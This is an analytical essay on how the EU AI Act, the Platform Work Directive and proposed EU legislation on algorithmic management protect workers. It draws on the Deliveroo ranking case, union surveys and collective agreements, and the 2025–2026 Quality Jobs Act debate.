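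Article 26(7) is the provision written specifically for the workplace. Before using a high-risk system there, an employer must tell the affected workers and their representatives that they will be subject to it. This duty is narrow, since the employer does not have to explain which data the system uses, how it weighs them or why the company wants it, and does not have to wait for a response.

According to the European Commission's *Recital 92* page, this duty applies alongside employers' existing duties to inform or consult their workforce under EU or national law. The main EU rule is Directive 2002/14/EC, which requires consultation on decisions likely to change the organisation of work substantially. It covers only companies with at least 50 employees or establishments with at least 20, as each member state chooses. Article 26(7) therefore adds most in small firms, where no such duty exists.

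Under Article 26(11), employers must also tell people when a high-risk system makes or assists decisions about them. Article 86 lets a person who suffers a significant adverse decision ask for a clear explanation of the system's role in it. An employee passed over for promotion could use the explanation to decide whether to bring a claim.

### Emotion recognition and more favourable rules

The Act's ban on emotion recognition at work has applied since February 2025, and the Commission's guidelines of that month extend it to job interviews. It is the only prohibition in the Act that is specific to workplaces and education, and employers cannot avoid it through documentation or consent.

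The ban on emotion recognition at work is limited by the Act's definition of the term, which covers only inferences from biometric data such as a face or a voice. A call centre may not use software that detects irritation in an employee's voice, but the ban does not apply if the software looks for it in written chats. That system will probably still be high-risk because it evaluates behaviour. Enforcement also came late. In May 2026 the Commission noted that the enforcement rules would apply only from 2 August and that member states had not finished appointing authorities.

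Article 2(11) allows member states and the EU to keep or introduce laws that protect workers better when employers use AI, and to encourage or allow more favourable collective agreements. The Act otherwise harmonises the market, so without this provision a company could argue that a national rule blocks the sale of a product that meets EU requirements. German works councils, for example, have a right of codetermination over technical equipment designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. Article 2(11) protects such rights from that argument, but it adds no protection for workers in countries without comparable laws or agreements.

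### Does the Act lack specific protections at work?

Philipp's 2024 statement that the Act lacks specific protections for individuals in their workplaces is wrong if taken literally. The emotion recognition ban and Article 26(7) are specific to work, and point 4 puts most software for hiring and supervising people under the Act's strictest conditions short of a ban.

A narrower version of his criticism holds. The Act gives workers a right to know about a high-risk system, but no right of their own to be consulted about it, negotiate its use or refuse it. It also sets few limits on what an employer may do with a compliant system. Software that measures every pause at a warehouse packing station can meet the requirements on data, logging and oversight and still make the job miserable. Whether the employer may use it that way depends on the GDPR, labour law and any collective agreement.

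Philipp's comparison with the Platform Work Directive suggests that he had this version in mind. He praises the directive for putting certain data off limits, such as private conversations, and wants its rules to cover all workers. The AI Act's requirements apply mostly to the system and the people who run it. Even its right to an explanation applies only after a decision has gone against someone.

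### Colclough's three principles

Colclough starts from the same gap and proposes three principles for a separate regulation of AI at work. She uses "AI" for any data-driven or algorithmic system that processes workers' data and affects their jobs, conditions or rights, a much broader definition than the Act's.

Under Colclough's principle of inclusive governance, employers would have to involve workers or their representatives before introducing a system and periodically afterwards. Workers could raise concerns, take part in assessments and negotiate red lines. She argues that no impact assessment can be meaningful without them, and that the Act does not do enough to respect social dialogue. She cites an OECD report in which workplaces that consulted workers about new technology also reported the best effects on productivity and working conditions. That is encouraging but does not prove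 that consultation caused the improvement, since well-run companies may be more likely to consult workers.

The charge about social dialogue is correct about the text. Recital 92 preserves consultation where it exists and Article 2(11) permits more of it, but the Act does not require any. Part of the reason is probably legal. The Act rests mainly on Article 114 of the EU treaty, which covers the internal market and excludes provisions on the rights and interests of employed persons from its ordinary procedure. This may be why the recital calls even the duty to inform "ancillary" to protecting fundamental rights. A general right to consultation would fit better in a law based on the treaty's social policy chapter, so Colclough's proposal for a separate law suits the problem better than amending the Act would.

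Colclough's principle on the burden of proof would make employers show that their systems cause no harm or violation. She argues that workers should never have to prove that a system violated their rights, because they cannot see its training data or instructions. Equality law already shifts the burden to the employer once a claimant presents facts that suggest discrimination. Colclough would remove that condition and extend the rule to every kind of rights violation, which would be a considerable change for privacy or working time. Employers who buy their software would find this demanding, since they would have to prove that a product they did not design causes no harm. The Act's documentation and logs would make this easier, though the six-month minimum for keeping logs is short for a dispute that may take years.

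The third principle, a right to be free from algorithmic manipulation, is the least convincing as Colclough states it. She calls inferences about workers "in essence" manipulative, because they are opaque and shape what happens to people, and concludes that workers should have an ultimate right to reject AI systems. The Act's own ban on manipulation is far narrower. It covers only techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Colclough's version would cover both a program that predicts who is likely to resign and one that ranks applicants by experience. An individual veto would also be hard to use where a system organises a whole team. If a third of a delivery company's drivers rejected the dispatch software, the company would have to run two systems or abandon the first. The red lines in her first principle, which representatives negotiate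 for everyone, address the same concern more practically.

### Aloisi's case for using existing law together

Aloisi is more optimistic about existing law. He argues that applying the GDPR, non-discrimination law and labour law together can make workplaces fairer, especially when employees exercise their rights collectively. He treats the AI Act and the Platform Work Directive as further parts of the legal framework, outside this combination.

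His argument depends on each law making up for another's weakness. Equality law relies on complaints, and claimants struggle to get evidence. An algorithm can also sort workers by hidden traits that match no protected ground. The GDPR cannot fix the lack of a matching ground, but its rights to information and access, and the impact assessments it requires, can produce the evidence claimants need. However, its rule on automated decisions covers only fully automated ones, and employers can often justify processing data as necessary for a contract or as a legitimate interest. Labour law and collective agreements can set firmer limits, and the GDPR expressly allows national law and such agreements to regulate employees' data in more detail.

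Collective action matters because an employee who requests her data sees only her own score, and she needs her colleagues' scores to know whether it is unfair. Aloisi concedes that the GDPR's largely individual rights are poorly suited to systems that process data about whole teams. His approach works best where a union or works council has the money and expertise to use several laws at once, and it offers less to people without either. Colclough's proposal would put more of the work on the employer.

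### Deliveroo's rider ranking

An Italian case that Karagianni also cites shows what the law could achieve before the AI Act. Deliveroo's riders in Italy booked their working hours each week through an app, which opened the calendar at 11:00, 15:00 and 17:00 on Mondays. Riders with the best scores could book first, and the best hours had often gone by 17:00. One score measured reliability and fell when riders missed a booked session or cancelled it too late, while the other measured how often they worked at peak times.

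Three unions of the CGIL confederation sued Deliveroo, and the court in Bologna ruled for them on 31 December 2020. It held that the ranking discriminated indirectly because it treated all absences alike. A rider who stayed away on a whim lost as much as one who was ill, cared for a sick child or went on strike. The court counted union action among the personal beliefs that equality law protects. Deliveroo already made exceptions, such as when a technical fault kept a rider from logging in, so the court concluded that the company could have considered other reasons and had chosen not to. It ordered Deliveroo to pay the unions 50,000 euros and publish the decision.

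The case supports Aloisi on two points. The unions brought it without having to name an individual victim, and in 2021 Italy's data protection authority fined Deliveroo 2.5 million euros, partly because of how it informed riders about its algorithms. The case also qualifies Colclough's complaint about proof. Deliveroo did not show the court in detail how the algorithm worked, and under equality law this counted against the company, not the unions.

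It is less certain what the AI Act would add, because the ranking may not have been AI as the Act defines it. The definition excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people, so two scores combined by a fixed formula would probably fall outside it. If the ranking did qualify as AI, it would be high-risk under point 4(b), and Deliveroo would have the duties of both provider and deployer. It would have to assess foreseeable risks to fundamental rights before using the system and tell riders about the system. Article 26(7) refers to employers and workers, so self-employed riders might have to rely on the notice to individuals in Article 26(11).

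Even then, a bias check might have missed the fault, because a tester comparing men's and women's scores would not necessarily ask what happens to strikers. The unions would have asked at once, which is a good argument for Colclough's first principle.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), the Platform Work Directive, deals with this kind of case more directly. Its rules cover automated monitoring and decision-making whether or not the software is AI. Platforms must tell riders and their representatives the system's main parameters and the weight of each. They must evaluate its effects, including on equal treatment, at least every two years and involve workers' representatives. Riders can ask for an explanation of significant decisions and have a human review them. For riders who count as employees, the platform must also consult their representatives before introducing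 or substantially changing such a system, and the representatives may bring in an expert.

That last right depends on employment status, which platforms often dispute. The directive therefore introduces a presumption of employment. According to EUbusiness, about 5.5 million or more platform workers may be wrongly classified as self-employed. Equality law prohibited Deliveroo's ranking. The directive would not have banned it outright, but would have given the unions its parameters before they went to court. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law.

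### The position in late 2026

The European Union published the Digital Omnibus on AI, which revises the Act, in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026. The Commission had proposed linking the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards, with 2 December 2027 as the latest date for Annex III systems. Parliament and the Council instead made that date the fixed start. They did not amend point 4 of Annex III or Articles 2(11), 6(3) and 26(7). Benifei was right that the workplace rules would survive the revision, but employees must wait 16 months longer for most of them.

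Some will wait longer still, because of the exception for systems already on the market. The exception depends on when the provider first sold or supplied that type and model, so a provider may keep selling an old ranking tool to new customers after December 2027 as long as the design does not change significantly. It applies to "operators", which includes deployers, so employers who use such a tool would also escape the duty to inform workers under Article 26(7). Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, and the emotion recognition ban applies to both old and new systems.

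The Commission must now also issue guidelines on the deployer's duties in Article 26. They could clarify how much an employer has to tell its workers, but they cannot turn the duty to inform workers into a duty to consult them.

In May 2026 the European Commission also reported on whether Annex III, the list of high-risk uses, needed to change. Its *Bericht gemäß Artikel 112 Absatz 1 der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) proposes no amendment, only further monitoring. The Commission had received 547 responses to a consultation in the summer of 2025, and about 20 per cent of respondents suggested additions. It counted those who skipped the question as satisfied with the list, so the result is weak evidence of how many people actively support it. The Commission thought some concerns about AI at work were probably covered already, and left them to be clarified in its guidelines.

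The Commission also examined 3,791 incidents from an OECD database, reported between January 2024 and May 2025. About a tenth fell within the areas of Annex III. The employment incidents involved staff monitoring and software for hiring and dismissal, such as CV scanners. Point 4 probably covers all of these uses. The database relies mainly on media reports, as the Commission acknowledges, so it probably misses workplace software that employees do not know about. The finding is still plausible because point 4 is broadly worded.

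The Commission can add high-risk uses to Annex III by itself, but this would not address Philipp's or Colclough's objections, because it would only extend the same duties to more software. Only Parliament and the Council can change employers' duties to their workers under Article 26.

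## Collective bargaining and a separate law on AI at work

FES texts repeatedly discuss collective agreements and an EU directive on algorithmic management for all workers as ways to give workers the say over AI that the Act leaves out. The foundation itself promotes collective agreements. On an unsigned project page, *Collective Bargaining Agreements on AI at the Workplace*, it sees a need for concrete examples that unions can use. The directive is a trade union demand. Philipp reports that demand, but he himself asks only that the rules for platform workers apply to everyone. The difference is small in practice, since extending those rules would also take a new EU law. Colclough goes further and calls for a separate regulation herself.

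In WageIndicator's *Shaping the Future of Work* (2026), a joint interview with Birte Dedden of UNI Europa, Philipp says that bargaining and legislation have to happen at the same time. Legislation is slow and its enforcement even slower, he says, while a local agreement can close a gap quickly.

### The surveys with UNI Europa

FES and UNI Europa, whose member unions represent about 7 million service workers, first surveyed employees in 2022. According to Philipp, only a third knew of algorithmic tools at their workplace, and 47 per cent wanted strong collective agreements on technology and data protection. He gives no sample size. The first figure measures awareness rather than use, because employees may not know that a program sets their shifts.

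The second survey went to trade unionists. UNI Europa sent it to affiliates in 43 countries between May and September 2023, and *Collective Bargaining Practices on AI and Algorithmic Management in European Services Sectors*, by Brunnerová, Ceccon and colleagues, reports the results. The survey received 148 responses from 32 countries, but the paper bases most of its figures on 90. France and Belgium supplied more than a quarter of the responses. Philipp calls the survey non-representative, and unions that already cared about AI were probably more likely to answer.

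Of the 90, 20 per cent reported a collective agreement that deals with AI, 69 per cent had none and 11 per cent did not know. Philipp's article gives the share without an agreement as 62 per cent, but he seems to have confused it with the share in the report who considered AI a relevant topic for their bargaining. The correct, higher figure would have supported his argument better.

Another 42 per cent figure, for unions negotiating on AI, should be read more loosely because Brunnerová and colleagues include talks that are not strictly collective bargaining. One respondent ticked "We bargain on this topic" for tools that no company had yet wanted to introduce, because the union would insist on being involved if one did.

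The unions bargain mostly about data protection, with 43 per cent negotiating over compliance with privacy law. Only 13 per cent negotiate over a right to overturn automated decisions, though another 68 per cent would like to. Just 8 per cent bargain over CV screening or automated interviews, perhaps because unions represent people who already have jobs. Because so few unions bargain over hiring software, the AI Act's rules matter most there.

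Brunnerová and colleagues asked why agreements lacked provisions on AI. The reasons given were that talks had only just begun (17 answers), that the matter was not yet necessary or other things came first (12), that an employer refused to discuss it (7), and that information was lacking (5). A directive could help with refusals and missing information, but it would not give a small union more time or change its priorities.

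### What the agreements contain

Brunnerová and colleagues also collected 31 agreements with provisions on AI and analysed 30 of them, half from Spain and eight from Germany. They chose the agreements for these provisions, so the collection shows what negotiators have agreed but not how common such provisions are. Training is covered in 22 agreements, and 18 cover the involvement of employees or unions in new technology. Only three deal with monitoring, and only one with the use of AI in recruitment, work organisation or assessment.

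The strongest example is Norway's basic agreement for 2018–2021 between the main employers' and union confederations, NHO and LO, which covers "control measures", including monitoring. An employer may introduce them only as far as necessary and for reasons based on the company's operations. Employees must first be told the purpose, the practical consequences and the expected duration. If either side wishes, the two must try to reach a local agreement, and if they fail, each can take the case to its confederation. They must also evaluate the measures regularly. Article 26(7) of the AI Act, by contrast, only requires an employer to announce the system.

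Other clauses have less to do with algorithms. Just Eat's 2021 agreement with Spanish unions stops the company from contacting workers outside working hours, except in exceptional circumstances or to send couriers their weekly schedule. This protects couriers' time off but does not affect how the software distributes orders. The Finnish agreement for salaried employees in information technology, in force from 2023 to 2025, sets up a working group in which employers must discuss subjects including the effects of AI on these employees' work, but it does not limit what employers may introduce.

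FES publishes such clauses in a public database, last updated in December 2025. Dedden says the second round of research found many more agreements in Spain and Italy. The Italian ones name a technology, such as chatbots in contact centres, and set rules for it, which makes them easier to apply than a general promise to consult. She sees a divide with Central and Eastern Europe and notes that unions fighting for survival have little time for AI training. Philipp adds that even the best agreement is worthless if management ignores it.

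FES published the second report in September 2026. WageIndicator's *AI, algorithmic management and collective bargaining in European services* (2026), a summary of a conference presentation with the same title, says that 67 per cent of European employers monitor workers with AI or algorithmic management and that almost none of this monitoring is regulated. The claim about regulation is wrong if taken literally, because the GDPR applies to any monitoring that uses personal data. It is more plausible as a claim about collective agreements.

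Law can also make agreements easier to reach. In *Global case studies of social dialogue on AI and algorithmic management*, Doellgast, Appalla and colleagues (2025) find that social dialogue works better where employers cannot easily avoid it and workers have support for a collective voice. Since 2021, Spain has required companies to tell workers' representatives the criteria and rules behind algorithms that affect working conditions or access to jobs. This may have helped Spanish negotiators, but the evidence is weak because it consists of half of a hand-picked collection of agreements.

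### The conference of December 2025

FES and UNI Europa discussed both remedies at a conference in Brussels on 11 December 2025, "The Future of Quality Jobs and Workplace AI: Regulation for Innovation", three weeks after the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus. The organisers report in the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *The Future of Quality Jobs and workplace AI* (2025) that the panellists agreed that innovation lasts only if companies use technology responsibly, and that workers' wellbeing drives innovation.

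Valerio De Stefano, a labour lawyer at Osgoode Hall Law School in Canada, gave the keynote. He argued that democracy should extend to the workplace, and that employees should therefore have a say in which technologies a company uses and how. In his view, collective bargaining should protect that right.

The two speakers from business, Adelina Dabu of the Concordia Employers' Confederation and Antonio Grasso of the European Digital SME Alliance, stressed that good jobs depend on strong European companies, which would need to invest in skills and in dialogue with workers. Estelle Ceulemans, a member of the European Parliament, discussed the EU's deregulation agenda. She and the trade unionist Fredrik Söderqvist were among those who warned against weakening workers' rights in the name of simpler rules.

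On the second panel, Federica Cochi of the Italian union APIQA CGIL called the choice between workers' rights and innovation a false one, and Chiara Monti of the Commission said that technology can reach its potential only if people trust it. Justin Nogarede, co-author of an FES study on enforcement, complained that authorities do not enforce existing laws such as the GDPR. Benifei agreed that better enforcement would help workers considerably even before any new legislation, a point that opponents of a directive can also use.

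### What Parliament asked for

Six days later, Parliament formally asked the Commission to propose a law on algorithmic management. The request passed by a large majority, according to industriAll Europe, a federation of manufacturing unions. Article 225 of the EU treaty lets Parliament make such requests. The Commission may decline but must give its reasons.

The European Parliament's *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) recommends rules for every worker and employer in the Union. It takes its definition of algorithmic management from the Platform Work Directive, so the rules would apply whether or not the software is AI. They would cover a ranking like Deliveroo's if an ordinary employer used it on its staff.

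Parliament's recommendations would change four things for employees:

- **Information:** Employers would have to explain in writing what a system does, which data it collects and how it affects working conditions. Job applicants would learn about automated decisions when they apply.
- **Consultation:** A new system that directly affects pay, evaluation, tasks or working time would count as a substantial change in work organisation, which employers must discuss with workers' representatives under the 2002 directive.
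- **Bans:** Employers could not process data on workers' emotions, private conversations or time off duty, or use data to predict whether someone will join a union.
- **Human decisions:** A person would have to decide on hiring, dismissal, contract renewal, changes in pay and disciplinary action.

The ban on emotional data would also cover written chats, which the AI Act's ban on emotion recognition does not. The consultation rule relies on the 2002 directive, which excludes small companies, so their workers would probably be informed but gain no right to be consulted.

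Parliament's request is close to what Philipp wants but well short of Colclough's principles. It calls for consultation but does not require the employer and the workers to agree, and it does not include a general reversal of the burden of proof or a right to reject a system. Parliament also makes the request conditional on an impact assessment and a test of the effects on competitiveness and small businesses.

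In reply, the Commission promised a legislative act, subject to the outcome of its consultation with employers and unions. It added that EU action should also support the use of AI at work. Agence Europe's *Algorithmic management at work* calls the Commission's intentions vague, which is fair because the promise did not settle what the law would contain.

### The Quality Jobs Act

That law is to be part of the Quality Jobs Act, which Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced in September 2025. Twelve trade union organisations and 22 employers' organisations took part in the Commission's first consultation, held in December 2025 and January 2026. The European Commission's *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026) lists algorithmic management as one of five subjects for the second round, from July to September. The others are health and safety, subcontracting,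 the digital and green transitions, and enforcement.

Unions want a separate directive on AI within this package. In Finunions' *Algorithmic management is already part of everyday working life* (2026), David Espinosa Gutiérrez of UNI Europa asks for common rules in all sectors and for workers to be involved before employers introduce a system. In August, however, Angene wrote in *The EU Quality Jobs Act* (2026) that it was still open whether the Commission would propose new measures on every subject and what legal form they would take.

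*Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) reports that at the end of November the Commission hoped to adopt its proposal, with a chapter on algorithmic management, in early December. On 1 December, 800 workers rallied outside the Commission's headquarters, and EFBWW, the construction workers' federation, was still waiting for the proposal to be published. Adoption by the Commission would only start the legislative process. The Commission proposed the Platform Work Directive in December 2021, and member states had until December 2026 to apply it, so employees outside platform work may also wait about five years for the new rules to apply.

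### The case against another law

Employers' associations object first to the number of laws that already apply. BusinessEurope (2026) wants the EU to act only where doing so adds value, and to simplify existing rules, including the Platform Work Directive, before adding to them. The German employers' confederation BDA goes further in *Competitive companies create quality jobs* (2026), demanding that the EU remove double regulation of AI at work and promote the use of AI instead of hindering it.

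For example, a company with 60 employees that buys software to plan shifts and rate performance may need a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR. It must assess risks to health and safety, and probably consult its staff if the software changes how they work. From December 2027 it may also have duties under the AI Act. Parliament's proposal would add requirements for written information, explanations of decisions, human review and further checks. Each duty has a purpose, but a company without a legal department has to work out for itself where they overlap.

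The timing strengthens the objection. The AI Act's workplace duties have been postponed, so nobody can yet measure which problems they will leave unsolved. The Commission also aims to cut administrative burdens by 25 per cent, or 35 per cent for small and medium-sized firms, and a new directive would work against that aim. If the directive discouraged companies from buying useful software, workers would lose as well, since Parliament expects such systems to reduce tedious tasks and prevent some accidents.

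Parliament's text also contains an example of the conflict employers fear. It would ban the processing of sensitive data such as ethnic origin or health, even to check for bias, while the revised AI Act allows employers to use such data to find discrimination. Read literally, the new ban would prevent the combined audit Karagianni wants. Better drafting could solve this, but the risk of such conflicts is a drawback of regulating the same software twice.

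Supporters reply that the existing laws leave gaps even when companies obey them. Aloisi had earlier put more trust in combining those laws, but he and De Stefano now argue that a system can satisfy data protection rules and still impose unreasonable targets or unfair schedules. They want the Quality Jobs Act to set minimum rights and keep employers responsible for software they buy. Better enforcement, which Benifei and Nogarede called for, would not prevent unreasonable targets that no law forbids.

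One OECD survey supports both employers and unions. *The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance* (Stan, 2026) reports its finding that 67 per cent of American firms use software to sanction workers, against 4 per cent in Europe. Employers can take this as a sign that European law already prevents the worst practices, although other differences between the two could also explain the gap. But most of these tools are not AI, so the AI Act would not cover them. This is the unions' main reason for wanting a law that applies whether or not a tool counts as AI.

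### Does involving workers help adoption?

The evidence that more rules would slow adoption is mostly indirect. Parliament cites a figure that 64 per cent of small and medium-sized firms see regulation or administrative burdens as their biggest problem, but this covers regulation in general. Aloisi and De Stefano cite an October 2026 Eurobarometer survey, which found that 42 per cent of small, medium-sized and somewhat larger companies already use AI or algorithmic management. Existing rules have therefore not prevented widespread use, though the share might be higher without them.

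FES and its partners claim that involving workers makes adoption more successful. Parliament agrees but cites no study where it says so. An OECD experiment in three German firms provides better evidence than the OECD report that Colclough cites. According to Aloisi and De Stefano, consulting workers in that experiment preserved the productivity gains and improved the quality of jobs. But the experiment covered only three firms, all in a country used to codetermination. The result also concerns how well the technology worked, not how quickly companies adopted it.

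The German result suggests why many companies may not consult employees without a law, although employers could argue that companies will do so if it benefits them. Consultation kept productivity gains intact, but the additional benefit went to the employees, so a manager who looked only at output would have had little reason to consult them.
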